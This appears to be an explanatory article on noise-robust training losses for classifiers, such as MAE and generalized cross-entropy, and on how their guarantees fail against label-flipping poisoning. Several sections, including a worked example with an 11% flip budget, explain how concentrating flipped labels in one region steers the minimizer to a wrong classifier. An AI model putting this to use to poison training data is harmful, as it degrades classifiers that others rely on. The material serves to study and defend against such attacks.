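# Noise-robust losses and loss correction when an attacker chooses which labels to flip

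## Random label noise and chosen label flips

Label noise means wrong labels in the data used to train a machine-learning classifier. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" looks the same in the data whether an annotator made a mistake or an attacker changed the label. Most of the theory deals with annotators' mistakes. Researchers have designed training losses and corrections with proofs that mislabelled data do little harm, provided that labels flip at random, at rates that depend at most on the class. An attacker has no reason to meet that condition. How much protection then remains depends on where each proof relies on the randomness.

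### Classifiers, losses and risk

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as an image, and returns one of k classes. It is trained on N examples, each consisting of an input and a training label y, the class recorded for that input. Most neural classifiers end with a softmax, which turns raw scores into k probabilities that add up to one. The class with the largest probability is the prediction.

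A loss L(f(x), y) is a number for how badly the output of a classifier f fits the label y. The expected loss over the whole population of inputs and labels is the risk:

R(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Nobody knows that population, so training minimizes the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the N available examples. This procedure is called risk minimization. The most natural loss for classification is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its risk is the error rate. But its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't minimize it directly.

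The standard replacement is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the training label. The loss is 0.11 at p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.01, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. This is useful with clean labels, since the largest losses mark confident mistakes. But if a network correctly puts all but a millionth of its probability on "cat" and the recorded label is "dog", the loss is at least 13.8, about as much as the total from 130 correctly labelled examples at p = 0.9. Training can then lower the average loss noticeably by moving the classifier towards that one wrong label.

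### From symmetric noise to chosen flips

Write y for the true label and ỹ for the label in the training set. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, express the random noise models through a transition matrix T, whose entries may vary with the input:

T_ij(x) = the probability that ỹ = j, given that y = i and the input is x

The local flip rate η_x is the probability that an example at x has the wrong label. The table orders the models by how much freedom they allow.

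| Model | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | T_ii = 1 − η, and T_ij = η/(k − 1) for every other class j, at every x | A software fault replaces one label in five with another class drawn by lot |
| Class-conditional noise | T_ij(x) = T_ij, the same for all examples of class i | Annotators record 20% of trucks as automobiles, whatever the truck looks like |
| Instance-dependent noise with a ceiling (Massart noise, two classes) | η_x ≤ η_max < 1/2 at every x | Annotators mislabel 40% of blurred trucks and 2% of sharp ones |
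| Chosen flips | Any labels ỹ that differ from the true ones in at most ρN places | An attacker relabels 2,500 of 50,000 images, all of them trucks seen from the front |

Experiments usually simulate the random noise models. For class-conditional noise, *Drainage* (2025) follows a common recipe on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. It relabels a fixed share of trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses and cats as dogs. For instance-dependent noise, it uses a model based on a deep network's prediction errors, so the wrong labels fall on images that are hard to tell apart.

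Massart noise keeps the chance of a flip below one half at every input, so the right label remains more likely than the wrong one, and a majority vote over many independent labels for similar inputs would recover the truth everywhere. For k classes, *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) puts the ceiling at (k − 1)/k when the wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes. With ten classes the ceiling is 90%, because even at 89% noise the true label is more frequent than any single wrong one.

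Chosen flips have no such ceiling, and their definition involves no probability. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, classifies them as poisoning attacks rather than noise because the attacker selects the examples and has a budget fixed in advance. Under noise, as he defines it, the examples are selected by chance and there is no budget.

### How many labels, and which ones

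Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs, with 60 of each taken outdoors. In one copy, random noise flips 50 cat labels and 50 dog labels. In another, an attacker flips the labels of 50 outdoor cats and 50 outdoor dogs. Both copies have a flip rate of 10% and the same transition matrix, with 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it, so comparing the matrices can't distinguish them. But about six of the 60 outdoor cats have the wrong label in the first copy, compared with 50 (83%) in the second.

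*Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) shows that, for two classes and the 0–1 loss, the risk on noisy data is the average flip rate η_x plus the population average of a term that equals 1 − 2η_x where the classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right. With the lottery, the weight 1 − 2η_x is about 0.8 everywhere, so each error adds a little less to the risk than on clean data, and the ranking of classifiers doesn't change. With the attacker's flips, the weight is 1 indoors and −0.67 outdoors, so calling an outdoor cat a dog lowers the risk. A learner that can tell indoor from outdoor pictures and minimizes its training errors will get the outdoor ones wrong, which are 12% of the total. The attacker could have achieved this by flipping only 6.2% of the labels, because 31 flips in each group of 60 are enough to make the wrong label the majority.

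The placement of label flips can also do damage when every local flip rate is below one half. Manwani and Sastry construct a case with 16 points whose true boundary is a curve, while the learner can only draw straight lines. The best line misclassifies two points. They set the flip rate to 12.5% at one of those two and to 40% at three points that the best line gets right. Another line gets the one right but the three wrong, so it makes four errors on clean data. It still has the lower noisy risk, because getting a point with flip rate η wrong instead of right adds 1 − 2η expected errors on the noisy labels. The three points add 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, while correcting the one removes 0.75.

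Two results from Diochnos isolate the effect of letting an adversary choose the examples. In the first, a model called malicious classification noise, a coin toss with probability η decides whether the adversary may act on each example, and the adversary then decides whether to flip the label. Being able to withhold flips gives the adversary no advantage over random noise. A learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, from a finite list that includes the true one, needs no larger sample than under random noise at rate η, because each withheld flip removes one training error from the true classifier and at most one from a bad classifier. In the second, the adversary has a budget and picks the examples itself. In Diochnos's example, a budget barely above ε/2 forces an error of at least ε. The method is the same as with the outdoor pictures, where the attacker flips a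 bare majority of the labels in enough groups to cover a share ε of all inputs.

That example uses an idealized learner and bit strings. For deep networks, Wei and colleagues kept the transition matrix T fixed and changed only which examples were mislabeled. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers labeling each image. Their noisiest label set uses a wrong answer wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, and 40.2% of its labels are wrong. They computed T from these labels and generated synthetic labels with the same T, choosing at random which examples of each class to mislabel.

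A standard image network trained with cross-entropy on the noisiest human labels reached 77.7% accuracy on clean test images, 9.0 points lower than with the matched synthetic labels. Forward correction, which uses T to correct for the expected noise, scored 7.1 points lower with the human labels than with the synthetic ones. On a milder set with 17.2% wrong labels, the gaps were 6.0 and 4.8 points respectively. Human errors are concentrated on ambiguous images. When Wei and colleagues split each class into five clusters of similar pictures, the flip probabilities differed between clusters, and they rejected the hypothesis of purely class-conditional noise with p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶.

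None of these workers had instructions to do harm, so the 9-point loss came from a placement of errors that nobody optimized. Uneven placement sometimes lowers accuracy only slightly or not at all. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, cross-entropy lost only 1.2 points and forward correction lost none. On CIFAR-10, a method called early-learning regularization did slightly better with human labels than with synthetic ones. But some uneven placements do ruin a classifier, and an attacker can search for them.

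### The attacker

From here on, the attacker changes training labels but not inputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a label modification attack. The attacker can flip at most a share ρ of all training labels, called the flip budget, and may know the training data and the learner's loss. Assuming knowledge of the loss is cautious but plausible, since the robust losses are published. The attacker wants to lower overall accuracy on clean test data, which the same paper calls an untargeted attack. This excludes attackers who want one particular input misclassified or who plant a backdoor that responds to a hidden trigger.

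In symbols, the attacker looks for the labels ỹ that

maximize P[ f_ỹ(x) ≠ y ], subject to ỹ_n ≠ y_n for at most ρN of the N examples,

where f_ỹ is the classifier that results from training on ỹ. This is an optimization wrapped around another one, because every candidate set of flips calls for a new training run. Practical attacks therefore approximate it, and the damage at a given budget also depends on the learner. With 20% of the labels flipped on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) records a loss of 7.1 points of accuracy for logistic regression and at most 0.75 for a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees.

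Noise-robust losses were developed to handle careless annotators' mistakes. They are also attractive against poisoning because they need neither clean reference data nor a step that finds the bad examples, and because a flipped label doesn't show who flipped it. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) list both unreliable crowd workers and label-flipping attacks as sources of noisy labels. They also cite error rates of 8.0% to 38.5% in real-world datasets. Going by the number of wrong labels alone, a loss that copes with such rates seems more than able to handle an attacker who can flip 5% or 10% of the labels.

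### What "noise-tolerant" means

Let f_clean be the classifier with the lowest risk on clean data under some loss, and f_noisy the one with the lowest risk on noisy data under the same loss. Manwani and Sastry call risk minimization under that loss noise-tolerant if

P[ f_noisy predicts y at x ] = P[ f_clean predicts y at x ],

with both probabilities taken over clean data. Ghosh and colleagues carry the definition over to k classes. They prove that a loss is noise-tolerant under symmetric noise below the (k − 1)/k ceiling if its values over all k labels add up to the same constant for every prediction, a condition that mean absolute error (MAE), proportional to 1 − p, meets.

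The definition compares only accuracies, so a loss can be noise-tolerant even if its minimizers on clean and noisy labels differ. With squared error, a linear classifier and two classes, for example, symmetric noise multiplies the best weights by 1 − 2η but changes no prediction's sign. Cross-entropy fails the definition even in this setting. Manwani and Sastry place three points on a line, at 5 and 10 with label −1 and at 11 with label +1, and let the learner choose only a threshold. On clean labels, the two-class form of cross-entropy puts the threshold at 10.51, which separates the classes. With 30% symmetric noise, it puts the threshold at 9.86, which misclassifies the point at 10.

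Both minimizers in the definition belong to expected risk, which averages over every way the random flips could have fallen. A learner has one training set, with one outcome of those flips. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) is explicit about this: for a finite sample, its theorem equates the clean minimizer with the minimizer of the noisy empirical risk averaged over the label-noise distribution. If the flips are random, a larger sample closes the gap. For the 0–1 loss, two classes, and a finite list H of classifiers that includes the true one, Diochnos gives a number of examples that suffices for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

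N ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Relative to this bound at η = 0, random noise multiplies the required sample size by 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and by 25 at 40%. With chosen flips, there is no such average to converge to, because the attacker decides which training labels are wrong. More data does not dilute the attack, since the attacker's budget is a share of the data and grows with it.

Deep networks add a difficulty even when flips are random, because they can memorize the wrong labels. Song and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which deep networks fitted an entire training set whatever proportion of its labels was corrupted. Such a network reproduces the flipped labels, and its empirical risk on the noisy labels is near zero under both MAE and cross-entropy. A proof that a loss is noise-tolerant therefore does not establish how accurate a network will be after a given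 number of training steps on one corrupted sample.

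## Symmetric losses and the proof that random flips cancel

Suppose a lottery replaces the label of an example with one of the k classes, each equally likely. A classifier's expected loss on that example is then the average of its losses on all k labels. For most losses this average depends on the prediction, so the random label favours some classifiers over others. For a symmetric loss it is the same whatever the classifier predicts. Ghosh and colleagues call a loss symmetric if, for some constant C,

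L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), k) = C, for every input x and every classifier f.

The table covers five losses, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives to the label y. The sigmoid loss is for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and its classifier outputs a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. This loss is a smooth version of the 0–1 loss, and β sets how steep it is.

| Loss | Loss on label y | Sum over all labels | Symmetric? |
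|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss | 0 if the prediction is y, otherwise 1 | k − 1 | Yes |
| Sigmoid loss | 1/(1 + exp(β y f(x))) | 1 | Yes |
| MAE | 2 − 2p_y | 2k − 2 | Yes |
| Squared error | 1 − 2p_y + the sum of all squared probabilities | Between k − 1 and 2k − 2 | No |
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | At least k log k, with no upper limit | No |

The 0–1 loss is symmetric because a prediction agrees with exactly one of the k labels, and MAE is symmetric because the predicted probabilities add up to one. Cross-entropy is not symmetric. With two classes, its sum over both labels is 1.39 if the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5, 2.41 if it gives one of them 0.9, and 4.62 at 0.99. Random labels therefore add more to the risk of a confident classifier than to that of a less confident one, even if the confident one is always right.

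### Two classes and the unhinged loss

The condition came from work on two-class problems. Manwani and Sastry proved that the 0–1 loss is noise-tolerant and found counterexamples for its usual substitutes. On their three points on a line, the exponential loss and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), fail under 30% symmetric noise, as cross-entropy does. In their small test on measurements of iris flowers with 30% of the labels flipped at random, a specialized search that minimizes the 0–1 loss scored 97.1% on the original labels, against 97.5% without noise. A support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss, fell from 98.7% to 83.7%.

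Philip Long and Rocco Servedio had already shown in 2010 that symmetric label noise can make any convex potential fail. A convex potential is a smooth convex function of y f(x), such as two-class cross-entropy, that falls towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer. For any such loss and any symmetric noise rate between zero and one half, there are three points that a straight line separates with a margin, but on which the linear classifier with the lowest noisy risk has an error of one half.

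*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* then identified the constant sum over the two labels as the property that the 0–1 loss has and the convex losses lack. The sigmoid loss also has this property, and so does the ramp loss, a hinge loss that stops growing once the prediction is wrong enough. Neither is convex, so training can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) presents a convex loss that is symmetric, the unhinged loss 1 − y f(x). This is the hinge loss without its floor at zero, and its values on the two labels always add up to 2. The 2010 theorem does not apply to it because it can become arbitrarily negative, so the learner has to keep the scores within bounds by other means. Apart from rescaling and shifting, it is the only convex loss that is symmetric. Symmetry makes the loss on one label a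 constant minus the loss on the other, so if both are convex, both are also concave, and only straight lines are convex and concave.

A similar result holds for k classes. In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) make any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all the labels. This turns squared error into MAE, up to constants, and cross-entropy into the multi-class unhinged loss, a linear function of the raw scores equal to the average score minus the label's score. Among losses that treat all classes alike and never increase when the label's score increases, the unhinged loss is essentially the only one that is both convex and symmetric. MAE, which applies a softmax first, is not convex.

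The unhinged loss also shows that a noise-tolerant loss can produce a poor classifier. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) describe three points in the plane, all labelled +1, and a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin. For one choice of their parameter, a quarter of the data sits at (1, 0), a quarter at about (0.05, 1) and half at (0.05, −0.1). The weight vector (1, 0) classifies everything correctly. But the unhinged minimizer of a given length points along the average of y·x, which is about (0.29, 0.20). Its score on the third point is 0.05 × 0.29 − 0.1 × 0.20, or about −0.006, so it gets half the data wrong even without noise. Symmetric noise multiplies the average by 1 − 2η without changing its direction, so the error stays at one half and the loss satisfies the definition of noise tolerance. As Long and Servedio acknowledge, minimizing the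 unhinged loss gives reasonable accuracy on natural data, so the example is mainly a warning about the definition.

Another way around the 2010 theorem is to change the classifier instead of the loss. If the label at x is +1 with probability a, symmetric noise changes that probability to (1 − 2η)a + η, which is on the same side of one half as a. Van Rooyen and colleagues conclude that if the learner can represent any function of x, every loss whose minimizer predicts the more likely label is noise-tolerant under symmetric noise. Cross-entropy is such a loss. The symmetry of the loss therefore matters in expectation only when the classifier is too simple to follow the label probabilities everywhere.

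### Symmetric noise keeps the ranking of classifiers

The first theorem of Ghosh and colleagues covers any number of classes and any kind of classifier. Under symmetric noise, the expected loss on an example with input x and true label y is

(1 − η) L(f(x), y) + η/(k − 1) × (the sum of the losses on all the wrong labels).

For a symmetric loss, the sum in brackets is C − L(f(x), y). The wrong labels therefore enter only through the loss on the true label. Substituting this and averaging over all examples gives

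R_noisy(f) = Cη/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) R(f).

The first term is the same for every classifier, and the second is the clean risk multiplied by a factor that is positive when η is below (k − 1)/k. A classifier with a lower clean risk than another therefore also has a lower noisy risk, so the two risks have the same minimizer.

Symmetric noise at rate η has the same effect as redrawing each label uniformly from all k classes with probability ηk/(k − 1), since one redraw in k returns the true label. If the loss is symmetric, its values over the k classes sum to a constant C, so a redrawn label has expected loss C/k for every classifier. Random flips cancel in this sense, and only the labels that are not redrawn distinguish between classifiers. Their expected share, 1 − ηk/(k − 1), is the factor that multiplies the clean risk.

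With ten classes, flipping 60% of labels evenly among the other nine classes is equivalent to redrawing two-thirds of the labels at random from all ten and leaving a third alone. The noisy risk is therefore a third of the clean risk plus a constant. For MAE the constant is 18 × 0.6/9 = 1.2, so two classifiers with clean risks of 0.2 and 0.5 have noisy risks of about 1.27 and 1.37. Their order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, which makes it harder to detect in a finite sample. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, for classifiers of limited complexity, the error from using a finite sample still vanishes as the data grow, although noise multiplies their bound on that error by the inverse of the one-third factor, making it three times as large.

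### Flip rates that differ between examples or classes

The second theorem lets the flip rate vary with the input, provided that the wrong labels still spread evenly over the other classes. The same substitution now gives

R_noisy(f) = a constant + E[ w(x) L(f(x), y) ], with w(x) = 1 − kη_x/(k − 1).

The weight w(x) is inside the average, so errors on examples with a high flip rate count for less and the ranking of classifiers can change. Ghosh and colleagues show that the minimizer stays the same under the extra assumption that some classifier has a clean risk of exactly zero. Since the loss can't be negative, that classifier has zero loss on every example, and no other classifier can do better under any positive weights. All the weights are positive if η_x is below (k − 1)/k at every x.

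If the lowest clean risk is r instead of zero, the theorem bounds the damage. The classifier f_noisy has the lowest weighted risk, so its weighted risk is no higher than that of f_clean, which is at most r because no weight exceeds one. Dividing by the smallest weight gives

R(f_noisy) ≤ r / (1 − kη_max/(k − 1)),

where η_max is the highest local flip rate. Suppose there are two classes and the best classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.98 on average, so that its MAE risk is 0.04. With local flip rates up to 40%, the bound is 0.2. A wrong prediction has an MAE of at least 1, because the true label then gets a probability of one half or less, so at most 20% of predictions are wrong. At 49% the bound rises to 2, the highest value MAE can take, and guarantees nothing.

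Kumar and Sastry, in *Robust Loss Functions under Multi-class Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call the requirement of zero clean risk "very restrictive". A softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly one, so MAE can only approach zero. The sigmoid loss doesn't reach zero either. For two classes, *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* uses a weaker condition, that some available classifier makes no errors on clean data. A sufficiently steep sigmoid loss is then noise-tolerant as long as every local flip rate is below one half. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) describes symmetric losses as the only known ones that tolerate this kind of noise without an estimate of the flip rates.

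The third theorem is about class-conditional noise, in which the wrong labels may favour one class over another. With the flip probabilities taken from the transition matrix T, Ghosh and colleagues this time use symmetry to eliminate the loss on the true label:

R_noisy(f) = C E[T_yy] − E[ the sum over wrong labels i of (T_yy − T_yi) L(f(x), i) ].

If the true label is more frequent than each wrong one, every difference T_yy − T_yi is positive, and the noisy risk is lowest when the losses on the wrong labels are as high as possible. Under the theorem, each of these losses is at most C/(k − 1), which is 2 for MAE. A classifier with zero clean risk reaches this maximum on every wrong label, so no classifier can have a lower noisy risk.

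The condition on T is stricter than the (k − 1)/k ceiling. If all the mislabelled trucks are labelled as automobiles, "truck" remains the most common label for trucks only while fewer than half of them are mislabelled, however many other classes there are. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) derives the same threshold for an ideal classifier. When the wrong labels are spread evenly over s classes, the threshold is a noise rate of s/(s + 1), which is 90% for nine classes and 50% for one.

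### The experiments with MAE

Ghosh and colleagues tested MAE, squared error and cross-entropy on two image datasets and four text datasets, with a different network for each dataset. They added noise to each training label independently, either symmetrically or using a random transition matrix that met the third theorem's condition, and measured accuracy on clean test data. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over six runs for three of these datasets. RCV1 is a collection of news articles in 50 categories.

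| Data | Loss | No noise | 30% symmetric | 60% symmetric | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 99.4 | 91.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| MNIST | MAE | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| RCV1 | Cross-entropy | 91.3 | 87.4 | 79.1 | 74.2 |
| RCV1 | MAE | 87.3 | 86.9 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 78.1 | 56.0 | 30.8 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAE | 78.1 | 70.1 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

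On MNIST and RCV1, the results roughly match the theory, with MAE losing about one point of accuracy at 60% noise. On CIFAR-10 it lost 25 points, although 60% is far below the theory's limit of 90%. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the lowest achievable risk may be large on CIFAR-10, or that there are too few examples. A large minimum risk doesn't explain the drop under symmetric noise, because the first theorem holds whatever the clean risk is. The remaining explanations are the limited sample and perhaps training that stopped short of the minimum. Ghosh and colleagues warn that MAE trains slowly because its gradient can become very small.

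Symmetry also doesn't fully explain the good results. Squared error isn't symmetric, yet it came within a point of MAE on CIFAR-10 at both noise rates, though it did no better than cross-entropy on IMDB film reviews. MAE's lead also seems to depend on training details. In Kumar and Sastry's later results for RCV1 with 60% noise, cross-entropy scored 53.2%, compared with 79.1% in the earlier results, while MAE scored 84.0%, only slightly less than before.

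All of these experiments flipped each label independently at random, with a probability that depended at most on its class, so they provide no evidence about an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

### The weight that turns negative

By choosing which labels to flip, an attacker controls where w(x) is small. η_x is then the fraction of labels the attacker has changed among examples the classifier can't distinguish from x, rather than a probability. The formula for the noisy risk still holds, but the proof of the second theorem fails at the step that requires every weight to be positive, because w(x) is negative wherever η_x exceeds (k − 1)/k. At those points, a higher loss on the true label lowers the noisy risk.

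That threshold still assumes that the wrong labels spread evenly, which an attacker with more than two classes would avoid. Write q_i for the share of training labels at x that name class i. The average MAE there is

2 − 2(q_1 p_1 + q_2 p_2 + … + q_k p_k).

This is linear in the probabilities p_i, so the minimum puts all the probability on the most frequent label. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves the same for symmetric losses in general. If the attacker flips labels at x to a single wrong class, the minimum moves to that class once it has more than half of the labels at x, regardless of the number of classes.

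This example has two classes, clean data that can be classified perfectly, a classifier flexible enough to fit any pattern, and a flip budget of 11%. If the flips are random, the weight on the clean loss is 1 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.78 everywhere, so the true classifier still minimizes the expected loss.

If the attacker spreads the same flips evenly over a region that holds 20% of the data, the flip rate is 0.11/0.20 = 55% inside the region and zero outside it. The weight is then 1 − 2 × 0.55 = −0.1 inside the region and 1 outside it. Unlike the true classifier, a classifier that is right outside the region and confidently wrong everywhere inside it has a clean MAE risk of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, all of it from the region.

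| Placement of the 11% | Noisy MAE risk, true classifier | Noisy MAE risk, classifier wrong in the region |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.22 | 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.4 = 0.53 |
| All in the region | 0.22 | 0.22 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.18 |

Counting labels gives the same answer. In a training set of 50,000 examples, the region contains 10,000, and the attacker has flipped the labels of 5,500 of them. The true classifier disagrees with those 5,500 labels, while the wrong one disagrees with only the other 4,500. Minimizing MAE therefore selects the wrong classifier, as it would for any number of flips above 5,000, and that classifier has 20% error on clean data.

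The attack depends on a flexible classifier. If a larger region, such as one holding 40% of the data, had to be classified all correctly or all incorrectly, the same flips would make up only 27.5% of its labels and the minimizer would stay correct. However, Manwani and Sastry's 16-point example shows that a rigid classifier is not a general defence.

Oyen and colleagues tested concentrated flips on a neural network with two hidden layers. Their data were ten clusters of points in the plane, each a separate class with 100 training examples. When flips were most likely deep inside the clusters and changed labels to the most plausible wrong class, accuracy fell significantly at noise levels of 10% and 20%. Uniform flips did little harm until they approached the tipping point. The concentrated flips were still drawn at random, though with uneven probabilities, so an attacker who chose each flip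 could probably do more damage with the same number.

Research on robust losses usually rules out such cases by assumption. Zhou and colleagues assume that the true label is more frequent than any other at every input, and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) also states the guarantee for data in which clean labels dominate. Zhou and colleagues support their assumption with the error rates that Song and colleagues give for real-world datasets, but these are averages over whole datasets. In the region above, 55% of the labels are wrong, compared with 11% across the dataset.

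They also make the better argument that any method needs the assumption unless it has other information. A learner that overruled the majority in the attacked region would be wrong on a dataset with the same labels where the majority was right.

Cross-entropy has the same error rate as MAE in the example. Its minimizer reproduces the label shares, so under random flips it gives the true class a probability of 0.89 and predicts correctly everywhere. In the attacked region it gives the wrong class a probability of 0.55, which leads to the 20% error. The MAE minimizer is more confident in the wrong class, giving it a probability of 1.

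## Bounded losses that give doubtful labels less weight

The guarantees for MAE concern the classifier with the lowest risk, and a network trained with MAE may never get near it. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained an image network on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. With cross-entropy, it reached 39.9% test accuracy after seven passes through the data. With MAE, its best result in 2,000 passes was 38.3%. This is underfitting, meaning that the model fails to fit even its training data. Cross-entropy also did better in the paper's main experiments with 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, where it scored 48.2% and MAE scored 9.0%.

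Most robust losses since then are designed to keep some of MAE's noise tolerance while training models about as well as cross-entropy does. They adjust each label's influence on training according to the probability the model already assigns to that label.

### How strongly a label pulls

Let p be the probability of the training label, as before, and ∇p the gradient of p with respect to the network's parameters. With MAE written as 1 − p, the two gradients are

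cross-entropy: −(1/p) ∇p
MAE: −∇p

The gradient of cross-entropy includes a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label. A label with p = 0.01 therefore has its gradient multiplied by 100, whether the label is right or wrong. Zhang and Sabuncu conclude that mean absolute error (MAE), which lacks this factor, treats every example equally, and that this makes it both robust to label noise and slow to train.

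The second half of that explanation is incomplete, because ∇p also depends on p. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, write the softmax probability as p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the raw score of the label minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. The slope of p with respect to m is p(1 − p), which is close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1. Multiplying this slope by the factors above gives the label's pull, which is how strongly it pushes its own margin up. The pull is 1 − p for cross-entropy and p(1 − p) for MAE. MAE therefore gives the most weight to examples of middling difficulty and very little to those that are very easy or very hard.

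An untrained network with k classes gives each label a probability of roughly 1/k. With ten classes, the initial pull is about 0.9 under cross-entropy and 0.09 under MAE. With 100 classes, it is 0.99 and 0.0099, so the pull under MAE starts a hundred times weaker than under cross-entropy. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards zero, so training with MAE can end before most margins have moved.

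Ou and Zhang tested this account by stretching MAE's pull along the margin axis, so that a new network starts where the pull is substantial, however many classes there are. With clean CIFAR-100 labels, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 71.0%, about the same as the 71.3% Zhou and colleagues measured for cross-entropy. With 40% symmetric noise, it rose from 1.3% to 60.6%, compared with 39.9% for cross-entropy. On 400 classes of WebVision, a collection of web images with unreliable labels, it rose from 0.25%, the accuracy of random guessing, to 71.9%. So MAE does poorly mostly because its pull is weak at the start of training, not because the task is difficult. However, with more than two classes, the stretched loss no longer adds up to a constant over all labels, so the symmetry proof doesn't cover it.

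### Generalized cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu's own remedy was generalized cross-entropy (GCE),

L = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

Generalized cross-entropy approaches cross-entropy as q goes to zero and equals MAE at q = 1. Its gradient is −p^(q−1) ∇p, where p is the model's probability for the given label. This is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by p^q. At q = 0.7, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, this factor is about 0.2 for a label with probability 0.1 and about 0.93 for one with probability 0.9. The table gives the resulting pull on the label's logit, p^q(1 − p).

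| Probability of the label | Cross-entropy | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

GCE is bounded, since no label can cost more than 1/q, or 1.43 at q = 0.7. It is also nearly symmetric. Its sum over all labels lies between (k − k^(1−q))/q, when the classifier spreads its probability evenly, and (k − 1)/q, when it is certain of one class. For ten classes and q = 0.7 that is a range from 11.4 to 12.9. Under symmetric noise, a narrow range limits how far random labels can distort the ranking of classifiers. Zhang and Sabuncu prove that

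R(f_noisy) − R(f_clean) ≤ η (k^(1−q) − 1) / (q (k − 1 − ηk)),

where R is the clean GCE risk. The bound is zero at q = 1. With ten classes, q = 0.7 and 40% noise, it is 0.114. A wrong prediction has p of one half or less and so costs at least 0.549. If some available classifier has zero clean risk, the noisy minimizer therefore gets at most 0.114/0.549, or 21%, of clean examples wrong.

The truncated form of GCE holds the loss constant when p is at or below a threshold t, so a label under the threshold has no gradient and drops out of training. With t = 0.5, the sum over ten labels varies by only 0.55 instead of 1.42, and the same calculation allows at most 8% errors. But a new network gives almost every label a probability below 0.5, so applying the threshold from the start would discard nearly all the data. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sabuncu trained on all the data for 40 passes, then checked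 all the labels every ten passes and left out those below the threshold until the next check.

In the original experiments of 2018, the losses had the following accuracies on clean test images, in per cent and averaged over five runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-10, class-conditional 40% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, class-conditional 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9 | 80.1 | 48.2 | 42.7 |
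| MAE | 67.0 | 45.5 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| GCE | 87.1 | 76.7 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
| Truncated GCE | 87.6 | 82.3 | 62.6 | 47.7 |

The class-conditional result on CIFAR-10 matters most for an attack. Only five of the ten classes had flipped labels, so about 20% of all labels were wrong, half as many as in the symmetric test. GCE still scored ten points lower than it did in that test, and lower than cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the flips were between very similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and that the networks may have become confident in the wrong labels. If so, the factor p^q no longer gave wrong labels less weight than correct ones.

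GCE also only delays memorization. In another test, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a small network for 100 passes with 40% wrong labels and measured accuracy at the end instead of at the best point. GCE scored 64.8%, hardly better than cross-entropy at 62.4%, while truncated GCE scored 79.1%.

### Mixing, normalizing and clipping

Other designs compromise between cross-entropy and MAE in different ways. In the formulas, p_1 to p_k are the class probabilities, and a, b, q, v and τ are settings.

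| Loss | Formula | Noise that its guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cross-entropy | (1 − v)(−log p) + v(1 − p) | None for the loss as a whole |
| Normalized cross-entropy | log p / (log p_1 + … + log p_k) | Symmetric noise |
| Active-passive loss | Weighted sum of normalized cross-entropy and MAE | Symmetric noise |
| Asymmetric GCE | ((a + 1)^q − (a + p)^q)/q | Any noise that leaves the true label far enough ahead at every input |
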